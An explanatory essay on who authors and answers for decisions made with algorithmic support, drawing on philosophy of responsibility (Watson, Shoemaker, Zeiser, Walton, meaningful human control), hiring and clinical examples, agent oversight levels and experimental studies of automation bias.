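# Human authorship and responsibility in algorithm-supported decisions

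## What is an algorithm-supported decision, and what kinds of responsibility attach to it?

An algorithm-supported decision is one that a person formally makes after software has processed some of the evidence. For example, a doctor reads a scan on which a program has marked suspicious areas, or a recruiter works through a list of applicants that a program has ranked. Such software is called a *decision-support system*. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes these systems as computer-based tools that help people analyse data, evaluate options and anticipate outcomes, and classes them as partially automated. Many use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, but they can also use rules written by a person.

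In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that read "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. Whether decision support follows that rule depends largely on what the software gives the person and when the person becomes involved, even if the computer appears only to calculate and leave the decision to the person.

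### Scores and recommendations

In *Owning Decisions* (2024), the philosopher Jannik Zeiser uses two terms from business analytics to classify what these systems produce. A *descriptive* system supplies information, such as a classification or a score, while a *prescriptive* system recommends an action. A program that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous is descriptive. Even a doctor who fully believes the output still has to choose between removing the mole, monitoring it and leaving it alone, and that choice depends on the patient's circumstances and on which risks the doctor and patient think are worth taking.

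Zeiser's example of a prescriptive system is a neural network for breast cancer treatment. Its designers trained it on patients' records and the therapies that doctors had chosen for them. For a new patient, the network calculates the probability that doctors would choose each possible therapy, and the designers suggest that doctors read these probabilities as recommendation scores. Strictly speaking, the output is a prediction about what doctors do, and it becomes advice when a doctor treats it as advice.

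The distinction between the two types therefore depends partly on how people use the output. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Formally, the tool was descriptive and officers kept the final decision. But observers quoted by the EDPS reported that the scores guided decisions about whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. Once an organisation has a usual response to each risk band, a score works much like a recommendation.

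Both types of system show users processed results instead of the raw evidence. The software has usually already selected which data to use and drawn inferences from them, so the output contains what the EDPS regards as a series of intermediate decisions. This processing also makes the tools useful, because a recruiter who had to redo all those steps would have no reason to buy one.

### Where the person comes in

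Engineers and regulators commonly describe a person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and an action follows. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives everyday examples. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or correct each case, as when software detects possible tumours in X-rays and a doctor confirms the diagnosis. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself but a person may intervene. For example, a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst can reverse the block. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody takes part in the individual case, as when a building's climate control adjusts the temperature automatically.

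The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. There is no diagnosis if the doctor never looks at the X-ray, but a blocked payment stays blocked even if the analyst never looks at it. Only the first arrangement is decision support in the strict sense, because its outcome depends on a person acting.

The same kind of work can fall under any of these headings. In a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in the UK, 37% automated rejections entirely, even though hiring is an obvious candidate for a human in the loop. The survey, by the background-checking company Zinc, appears in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a 2026 report on recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

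AI agents complicate the picture. Definitions vary, but an agent is usually a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal that a user has set, for instance by searching databases, writing files or making payments. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists four levels of human involvement:

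- The agent proposes and a person directs and approves every step.
- Agent and person collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent operates and a person observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

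Only the first of these keeps a human in the loop throughout. The middle two require approval at some points and let the agent act freely at others. IMDA accepts that such compromises are necessary because continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", and it advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Suppose a company uses agents to restock its warehouse. One agent reads the inventory, another estimates demand and compares suppliers, and a third drafts an order, then stops because the sum requires a manager's approval. The manager sees the order, perhaps with a short summary. If the first agent has produced a false inventory figure, the order may be far too large and still look normal. IMDA uses this error to show how mistakes spread from one agent to the next. The manager reviews the order but almost none of the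 steps that led to it. Agents therefore fit the definition of decision support when the manager approves the order, but by then they have done much of the analysis, including deciding which options the manager sees.

### Three kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" in several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal responsibility (being a cause of what happened), role-responsibility (having the tasks and duties of a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion, but may well not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it.

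In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of moral responsibility, and David Shoemaker later added a third.

*Attributability* concerns the question "Whose decision was it?" On Watson's view, as Levy summarizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Zeiser gives the examples of a lenient judge who makes lenient decisions and a careful doctor who makes cautious diagnoses. Porter and colleagues describe being responsible in this sense as being "an author" of what happened.

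*Accountability* concerns who deserves blame, or praise if things went well. Blame and punishment hurt, so it matters whether they are fair, and philosophers usually require that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. The debate about "responsibility gaps" begins with cases in which a computer system causes harm and nobody seems to meet those conditions. Watson distinguished accountability from attributability because of cases like that of a cruel person who grew up in squalid circumstances and may have had overwhelming difficulty learning to respect other people. Their cruelty is truly theirs and shows what they value, but it may be unfair to blame them for it as heavily as we would blame others.

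*Answerability* concerns who is in a position to justify or explain a decision. Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a complete theory of responsibility needs it as a separate conception. An answerable person can be assessed for the reasons they take to justify what they did. In a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker tied each kind of responsibility to a different quality that we assess in people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns the quality of their character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others.

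In everyday life the three questions often have the same answer, so we usually use one word for all of them. Zeiser gives two cases in which the answers differ. In one, a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision. Suppose the employee chose a supplier that later failed. The manager is now the right person to blame, but the choice reflected the employee's view of what makes a good supplier, and the manager may have to ask the employee for the reasons.

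Zeiser's other case concerns a decision-maker who relies on a "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot follow. If a clinician adopts such a system's output and the patient comes to harm, the clinician cannot satisfactorily explain why the treatment was right for that patient, because the considerations that produced the output are inaccessible. The clinician falls short on answerability but can still be to blame, since it may have been negligent to rely on such an output in the first place.

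Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's two stories about a married couple, George keeps giving Martha her least favourite flowers on their anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she finds out about his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought that Martha holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way in both, because his conduct reflects his judgement of what matters and he can be called on to justify it, though the second failure is much worse.

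Smith also denies that attributability without answerability is responsibility at all. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much of what a person does, but we don't hold people responsible for having it. Smith says this is because we don't regard them as answerable for it.

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "answerable". Smith uses it to mean that it makes sense to ask a person for a justification, whether or not they can give one. Zeiser uses it to mean that the person can explain and justify the decision. The clinician with the black box is answerable in Smith's sense, because relying on the output reflected a judgement that it was good enough to act on, but not in Zeiser's. Both senses are useful for decisions made with software, where people often face a fair demand for reasons and have none to give. Even if Smith is right that there is fundamentally one kind of responsibility,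 we can still ask separately whose judgement a decision reflects, who can justify it and whom to blame, and with these tools the answers often differ.

### Susan, and a puzzle

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter for a large company who has a large number of applications for one job. If she read them all herself, she would judge them by what she values in a candidate on the company's behalf. She aims for gender balance and diversity, though she occasionally puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes signs of a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics.

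But Susan has to decide in good time, so she uses a decision-support system that processes the applications, ranks them by useful skills and recommends promising candidates. She has a good general understanding of how it works, but some details remain opaque to her and hard to adjust, including how it weighs work experience against other skills and education, and how it treats a candidate's declared commitment to gender balance and diversity. Susan makes the final choice. Zeiser uses the case to argue for what he calls an attributability gap, in which a decision reflects values that the person who made it never endorsed.

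Susan is fictional, but the ICO found real employers in a similar position. Most of those it dealt with regarded their recruitment tools as decision support, reasoning that hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates themselves. The evidence it saw indicated that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. One of its case studies describes a manager who can see each applicant's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was told in training to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

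In this process, a person may consider a green applicant carefully, while a red applicant is scored and then rejected with a click. The manager had access to the red applicants' answers and the authority to advance any of them, and each rejection was formally the manager's own decision. Yet on the ICO's reading, the manager rubber-stamped those rejections. It seems, then, that a person can have the authority to make a decision, and formally make it, without contributing any judgement to it.

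## What makes a decision a person's own?

The hiring manager who rejected the red applicants at a glance had authority over those decisions but not *authorship*. A person is the author of a decision when it expresses their own judgement about what counts and why, so that they can answer for it. Philosophers were working on this idea well before recruitment software existed, mostly to explain cases such as addiction and hypnosis, in which a person acts but we hesitate to call the action their own.

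### Values, endorsement and choice

Gorman explains in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* that Watson first held that an action is a person's own when their values move them to do what they judge best, all things considered. Watson's later "self-disclosure" view of attributability is broader, because the action need only reveal the person's "fundamental evaluative orientation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Having such an orientation involves more than having preferences. Watson writes that to stand for something is to be ready "to defend, to affirm, to answer for" it (quoted in Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*).

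Susan, the recruiter, passes this test easily when she reads every application herself. If she prefers a candidate who trained junior colleagues to one with more certificates, her choice shows how she weighs team spirit against specialist skill. Now suppose her ranking tool puts certificates first and she follows it. The shortlist then reflects a view of what makes a good employee that isn't Susan's. Her decision to rely on the tool shows that she wanted to finish on time and was willing to leave some details unexamined. That is a judgement about how to do her job, and it needn't express any judgement about the candidates.

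Harry Frankfurt's account concerns a person's attitude to their own motives. He uses the term *second-order volition* for a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the action is in an important sense not the addict's own.

Susan meets this standard, since nothing compels her to follow the recommendation and she is content to be moved by it. But Frankfurt designed the test for motives that feel foreign to the person who has them, and Susan's motive is her own. The reasons that put one candidate above another are foreign to her because she hasn't seen them, so she can't approve or disapprove of them. An endorsement test for decision support therefore has to cover the tool's reasons as well as the user's willingness to follow it.

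In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of their own life. They are only part author because nobody chooses their talents, their birthplace or most of the options their society offers. Raz thought people could still shape their lives if they had the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

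This suggests that Susan can be part author of a hiring decision. Choosing from a limited field doesn't disqualify her, because every recruiter chooses from the people who apply. But a tool can limit the field in ways she would care about. If it has removed everyone who took a career break, her choice among the remaining five may be entirely her own, but the exclusion of the others is not. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process with this structure. The people at the selection meeting and the final interview exercise real judgement, but only over candidates the AI ranked highly enough, and no human sees the rest.

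Raz also believed that reason usually leaves several options open. Kozlovski discusses Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases a person can create a new reason to pursue one option by committing to it. Susan might face a similar choice between a brilliant specialist and someone who would hold the team together. Two good recruiters could choose differently without either making a mistake, and we would learn a lot from their choices about what each of them values.

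A ranking makes this kind of choice hard to notice. The software has to put one candidate above the other, so its designers put both qualities on a single scale, whether or not a common scale makes sense. In Kozlovski's own example, an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions has to weigh deterrence against reconciliation, and justice against expedience. Designers could give each consideration a weight and have a computer calculate the "best" response, but Kozlovski thinks they would have to invent a unit of measurement that may not exist.

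The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a related distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He used *deciding* for a computation that someone could in principle program, and *choosing* for what requires judgement. Once the weights are in place, Susan's tool can decide in this sense who comes first, but whether to value experience more than education is a matter for choice. We can therefore look for an author by asking who chose the weights, but if a program derived them from thousands of past hiring decisions, there may be no such person.

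### Zeiser's attributability gap

Zeiser builds on Watson's view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision belongs to a person insofar as it reflects that person's value judgements.
2. A tool that recommends an action presupposes value judgements about the goal, the acceptable means, and how to weigh costs and side effects.
3. When a person follows the recommendation, those value judgements can significantly influence the outcome.
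4. The person may never have endorsed them, often because they can't see them.
5. In that case, the decision reflects values that the person hasn't endorsed, and it is to that extent less theirs.

This *attributability gap* can exist even if the tool makes no factual errors. Following Baum and colleagues, Zeiser distinguishes two ways a user and a system can disagree. If the tool has recorded three years of experience for a candidate who has eight, they disagree about a fact, and careful checking might reveal the error. If the tool has the right number but gives each year more weight than Susan would, they disagree about how much experience should count, and checking the facts won't help her.

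A person can also make a decision that reflects condemnable values they don't hold. Kozlovski retells a story from Baum and colleagues about Herbert, an HR executive who rejects an applicant called April because his hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert doesn't know this, and he has good reason to trust the system because it is accredited. April has suffered discrimination, but it would be unfair to conclude from this decision that Herbert is racist, since the judgement that excluded her wasn't based on anything he values.

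Zeiser argues that a decision expresses a recruiter's agency only if the recruiter had actual insight into what the tool treats as valuable. Suppose Susan's tool happens to weigh everything exactly as she would, so that its shortlists match her values perfectly. In Zeiser's view, the gap would still remain if she lacked that insight.

This may seem too strict if Susan would approve of the weights on seeing them. Gorman's account is a useful check because it is much more lenient than most. On this view, an action is attributable to someone if they *would* approve of their motive on reflection, even slightly, whether or not they actually reflect. But the approval must be connected to the action. Gorman imagines Theresa, who decides to finish a work assignment and then drifts into writing thank-you emails to her relatives. The emails are still attributable to her because she gave some weight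 to writing them, and the same part of her psychology helped cause her to write them.

The lucky match lacks this connection. Susan's values agree with the tool's weights but did not help produce the ranking, which would have been the same if she had valued something else. Gorman was writing about motives within one person's mind, so applying the account to software extends it. Still, the account suggests that Zeiser is right about luck even if we require very little reflection.

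Insight may be hard to get. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear "because of its creaminess". That is a reason to eat a banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess should outweigh the pear's sweetness. The same problem is more serious when a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. If the only reason given is the first patient's age, the doctor doesn't know which trade-off she would be endorsing.

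### Value judgements in plain information

Zeiser thinks that using only descriptive systems, which recommend nothing, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that accepting a claim as true can involve a value judgement, because we have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

The program that labels some moles "potentially cancerous" calculates a probability that each mole is cancerous, and its designers have to choose the probability at which the label appears. If they regard missing a cancer as *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, then for a mole with probability *p*, the expected harm of leaving the label off is *p* × *c*, and the expected harm of showing it is 1 − *p*. Showing the label is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The label should appear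 above 10% if the designers think a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and above 1% if they think it is 99 times as bad.

A cautious doctor who would want to remove any mole with a 5% chance of being cancerous might use the program with the 10% threshold. It shows no label for a mole at 5%, so she sends the patient home. Her decision reflects a higher tolerance for risk than her own, and she can't tell this from her screen. The output depends partly on somebody's opinion about how many unnecessary operations are worth doing to avoid one missed cancer, but it looks like a fact about the mole.

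If the program displayed the probability, the doctor could apply her own threshold. Designers would still make other value judgements when deciding which data to collect and how to classify it. Zeiser cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender made the most errors on women with darker skin. The main cause was unrepresentative training data. The designers may not have made any deliberate value judgement, but correcting the problem requires several, since somebody has to decide what counts as a representative range of human faces.

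Zeiser admits that everyone outsources some of this work. A doctor who relies on a clinical trial also relies on the researchers' view of how much evidence is enough. He thinks machine learning may be worse because it involves value judgements at many stages, and designers often make them by intuition without writing them down. That seems to be a difference of degree, and it will vary between tools. Zeiser concludes that attributability comes in degrees, and that whether a gap is a problem depends on how much it matters that this particular person's judgement shapes the decision.

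### Walton's five points

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that a person must do more than endorse a decision for it to be their own. Walton is an independent researcher and the founder of Surmado, a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. The paper's main example is a firm that trains a hiring tool on its old records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter can override the tool at any time, and the firm can always say who approved each decision. But nobody at the firm asked what a high performer ought to be. They all used a definition that came from the data and the vendor's choice of what to predict.

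Walton calls that answer part of the *evaluative frame* of the decision, meaning its purpose and the standards for judging it. Authorship is the exercise of judgement over this frame by someone who can answer for it, and it has to happen at five points:

- *Ends.* Someone decides what the system is for, such as whether a hiring tool should predict how long people stay, how productive they are, or something harder to measure.
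- *Standards.* Someone decides what counts as a good output, using criteria that don't come from the model itself.
- *Verification.* Someone decides what to check, against what, and before which consequences follow, and makes sure that the checking happens.
- *Acceptance.* Someone decides that a proposal should become an action, as when a low ranking becomes a rejection letter.
- *Final form.* Someone stands behind the result, including consequences that they didn't intend but could have foreseen.

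Walton's example of successful authorship with AI is a doctor who uses it to draft notes after seeing a patient. She wants an accurate record, and her profession has standards for one. The software may write almost every word, but she compares the draft with what happened during the visit, corrects it, signs it and takes responsibility for it. The paper is another example. Walton used several AI models for searching, drafting and revising, but set the paper's thesis and standards, checked every citation and takes responsibility for the result.

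Walton says that the doctor adopted her profession's standards, though she didn't invent them, by joining a profession that holds its members to them. Some people can therefore settle the ends and standards once, far from any particular case, while others handle verification, acceptance and final form each time. But buying a tool that happens to contain a definition of merit doesn't count as adopting that definition.

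Walton contrasts this with Zeiser's view. Walton takes Zeiser to be satisfied if the recruiter could endorse the tool's values, for example by giving a sensible defence of its definition of "high performer" if asked, even without having thought about it before. Walton objects that being prepared to defend a standard is different from having set it. The contrast is probably smaller than Walton suggests, because Zeiser's gap arises when the user hasn't endorsed the tool's values, even if those values happen to match the user's own. A clearer difference is that Zeiser looks for the values of the person making the decision, while Walton allows somebody else to have authored the frame.

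Walton also says that each of the five points is necessary, and that a serious failure at any one can defeat authorship of the whole decision. It is doubtful that verification is necessary in this way. Suppose Susan has chosen her own criteria but reads an application too quickly and misses a qualification. Her decision is careless, but it still seems to be hers, just as a hasty judge's verdict is the judge's own. Authorship seems to require only that she considered whether her standards apply to the case in front of her. Thorough checking has more to do with the quality of the decision.

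### Can control be present while authorship is missing?

A popular alternative view is that we should secure control. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people feared that machines would kill without anyone being responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed it into a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the idea that we are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is our own, and extended it to systems made up of people and machines. Their theory has two conditions.

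The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if the reasons or facts were different. One program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can fail to track. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow, so it wasn't tracking the difference between the animals.

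The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's problem, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

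Susan's tool could plausibly pass both tests. It ranks candidates by skills the company wants, and the ranking would change if the company asked for different skills. Susan has a good general understanding of how it works, she knows that rejected applicants may blame her, and she can ignore any recommendation. Yet she never considered how the tool compares work experience with education, and perhaps nobody else at the company did either.

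Zeiser's explanation is that the theory of meaningful human control doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always track its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. So a tool can be under such control and still carry out values that its user doesn't share.

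Walton's explanation is that both conditions presuppose an evaluative frame and concern control within it. For example, software might sort customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The operator understands the software and works through the complaints in the order given, without asking how sure a prediction should be before she acts on it. Walton concludes that the operator has complete control within the right frame but has authored very little.

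Defenders of control have several replies, one of which is that the system must track the *relevant* moral reasons. A hiring tool that copies an old prejudice doesn't do so, so it already fails the theory's test. This is a good reply for biased tools, but it doesn't help with the complaints software, where the frame is fine but the operator hasn't thought about it.

Another reply is that critics understate the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive it from a requirement that people understand *and endorse* the process that leads to their actions. They compare systems that fail this requirement to people who have been brainwashed, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to their own. This is very close to Zeiser's worry. However, their formal statement of the condition requires only that at least one person in the chain understand the process or be in a position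 to understand it. An engineer at the vendor could therefore satisfy it even if Susan thinks only about her deadline.

A defender could also strengthen the theory, as *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) does for creative work with generative AI. Artists often discover what they want as they work, so Cao requires that their reasons can form and change during the process. Artists must also reflect on those reasons, the reasons must affect how the work develops, and artists must be able to reject the direction the system has taken by default. In hiring, this would mean that Susan could revise her idea of a good candidate while reading applications, and that the revision would change who gets an interview.

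With those additions, control would cover most of what Zeiser and Walton want, and the remaining disagreement would be largely about wording. A remark by Watson, quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven (2008), suggests why the ideas are so close. On the self-disclosure view, control matters only because its absence indicates that the conduct wasn't the person's own. The two concepts are still worth separating. Control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it belongs to a whole system, and anyone in the chain can supply the required understanding, whereas authorship connects a decision to a particular person or body. It may be enough that somebody is in control if we are worried about a runaway weapon, but not if April wants to know who judged her application.

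### Should officials express their own values?

The accounts so far may seem wrong for public officials. A benefits officer should apply the law, and we would be alarmed if she decided by her personal views about who deserves help. If authorship means deciding by one's own values, perhaps officials should have as little of it as possible.

This objection succeeds against a crude version of the self-disclosure view. Zeiser partly avoids it by describing Susan's values as those she holds "on behalf of her company", which express her character *as a recruiter*. Walton's notion of adoption goes further, because an official can adopt the law's standards as the right ones for her role even if she would have voted for different ones.

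Adopting the law also leaves the officer with much to judge. Suppose claimants lose a payment if they miss an appointment "without good reason". The officer may think the rule is harsh, but she still has to judge whether a child's fever is a good reason. She is the author of that judgement, even though the legislature wrote the rule. Now suppose a tool labels claimants "non-compliant" after two missed appointments, whatever the cause, and she stops payments because of the label. A software setting then determines a question that the law left to her judgement, and neither she nor the legislature has decided that fevers don't count.

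Meaningful human control addresses the first half of this problem well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, and possibly not its driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. We want something similar from an official's software. But tracking the law's reasons doesn't settle cases that the law deliberately leaves to a person.

### What about habit and borrowed opinions?

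A more general objection is that hardly anyone meets these standards. Experienced recruiters reject applications out of habit, and new ones copy their colleagues. If those decisions aren't their own either, software hasn't changed much. If they are, it isn't obvious why decisions made by following a tool should be different.

Habits are easier to treat as a person's own. Gorman's account lets us attribute unreflective actions to people as long as they would partly approve of what moved them. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, follows the idealist philosopher F. H. Bradley in holding that people can be blameworthy for bad habits because habits are, in principle, open to revision. A recruiter who notices that she always skips applicants with long commutes can ask herself why and stop. Susan can't question or change a weighting she doesn't know about.

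Opinions borrowed from colleagues are a harder case. Susan could ask a colleague why he prefers one candidate, and he could reconsider if the question embarrassed him. But people often follow colleagues without asking, and Susan might learn more about a well-documented tool's criteria than about a secretive colleague's. It seems right to accept that such human decisions also have weak authorship. Walton accepts this, arguing that people failed the authorship standard long before AI, but that organisations can now more easily install standards that nobody has examined, and that this is harder to notice. Walton adds that the authorship standard isn't absurdly demanding, since the doctor with AI-drafted notes meets it at normal working speed.

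### Can an institution be the author?

It may be a mistake to focus on one person, such as Susan, because many people contribute to the decisions of companies, courts and ministries. Walton points out that a film has hundreds of contributors and still has a structure of authorship. On this view, authorship of a decision can be spread among the people who set the goals, chose the model, designed the checks and accepted the output, as long as someone exercised judgement at each step and we can reconstruct who did what.

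Two hypothetical companies use the same hiring software with the same settings. At one, a committee spent a day discussing how to treat career breaks and whether "high performer" suited the jobs it was filling, then approved the settings and told its recruiters why. At the other, the purchasing department compared prices, and nobody considered whether the criteria suited the jobs. The criteria are the first company's own, and Susan is the author of whatever judgement they leave to her, but they belong to nobody at the second company. The vendor may have thought hard about "high performer" as a feature of its product, but Walton argues that this isn't enough, because no one considered whether it was the right standard for this firm and this job.

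An institution can therefore be the author of a decision, but we shouldn't assume that "the company decided" whenever we can't find a person who did. An institution's authorship may also extend only to a rule. If the first company automated its rejections entirely and stood behind the rule, it would be the rule's author, but nobody would have judged any individual applicant.

### Working conditions for authorship

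Peer review is a simple case that brings these ideas together. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) discusses researchers who use AI to review other researchers' papers. The machine-learning conference ICML banned this on one of its reviewing tracks in 2026, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who did it anyway, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye thinks that whether reviewers own their criticisms matters more than whether they used AI. A reviewer can own a criticism that a model wrote if they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. A reviewer who submits an objection they couldn't explain does not own it.

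Where a criticism came from matters less, then, than what the reviewer did with it. Combining this with the accounts above, we can say that a decision made with software is a person's or body's own to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. *Standards.* Someone who answers for the decision has chosen the aims and standards that the software applies, or has considered them and adopted them for decisions of this kind.
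2. *Insight.* The person deciding understands those aims and standards well enough to notice when an output conflicts with them, or with their own judgement of the case.
3. *Exercise.* The person has actually considered whether the output is right for this case, using evidence or reasons within their reach. Having the power to do so isn't enough.
4. *Effect.* If the person had judged differently, the decision would have been different.

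An institution can satisfy the first condition on behalf of its staff, but the other three concern the individual case. All four can be met to different degrees. They don't require the decision to be correct, and they don't settle who is to blame. Reis-Dennis (2017) argues in *Responsibility and the shallow self* that we can justifiably blame people even for actions that reveal nothing significant about them. Being able to give reasons is good evidence that someone meets the conditions, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can follow a recommendation first and think of reasons later.

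The manager with the red applicants met the fourth condition, because any of them would have advanced if the manager had wanted it, but failed the third by never considering them. Susan also meets the fourth. Whether she meets the first depends on what her company did before giving her the tool. She only partly understands the tool. Whether she meets the third depends on what she does when the shortlist arrives.

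## How often do people accept recommendations without judging them, and do they know it?

Susan might invite the same candidates whether she considers her shortlist carefully or simply adopts it, so we can't tell from the outcome which she did. Psychologists usually test for this by giving people a wrong recommendation together with evidence that contradicts it. Anyone who follows the recommendation either didn't weigh that evidence or trusted the software more. Much of what we know about *uncritical acceptance* (adopting a recommendation without weighing it against the available evidence or reasons) comes from such experiments.

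### Pilots, prescribers and radiologists

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire for a group of pilots. Some had an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, compared with 25% of pilots who made the same mistake using a traditional paper checklist. The automation seems to account for the difference of 50 percentage points.

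*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated cues, or on their absence, when accessible evidence contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong cue, as these pilots did. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no cue. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not correct a drift in altitude if no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. A doctor would make the same error if she sent a patient home because the software had put no label on a plainly suspicious mole.

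In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) looked for omission and commission errors in 120 final-year medical students as they prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

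When Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong software suggestions about mammograms, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions.

### Failing to check, and following anyway

Two common explanations for these results are that people save effort by using the automated cue instead of looking at the evidence, and that they trust the system more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues build on these explanations to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the cue without checking it against the accessible evidence. In *strong* automation bias, a person follows the cue despite having attended to contrary evidence. Lyell's students, who looked up too little information, mostly illustrate the weak form.

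Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. Suppose a pharmacist has ten seconds for each alert, but opening the patient's full record takes five minutes. If she accepts a wrong alert, she isn't biased under this definition, because her job leaves her too little time to check the record.

Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong bias is a pathology study. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then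 again two weeks later with a prediction from a real AI model on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and less reliable on the rest.

When the experts had no time limit, the AI reduced the average error in their estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side of the threshold with the AI. But in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone saw a wrong prediction and ended up on the wrong side. A ten-second countdown didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it increased the error in the mistaken estimates from 19.4 points to 27.8.

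The 38 reversals probably don't all show strong bias. The experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Estimates of this kind also vary, so someone who first said 23% might have said 27% the second time even without AI. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so we can't tell how many reversals would have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues noted that the experts were mostly unwilling to adopt predictions that contradicted their first judgement. The experts did so in only 67 of the 560 cases, counting both corrections and new mistakes.

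Software can also influence people without reversing a decision. Psychologists measure this influence with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and her final estimate is 30%, she has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They describe this as *anchoring*, in which early information disproportionately influences a later judgement.

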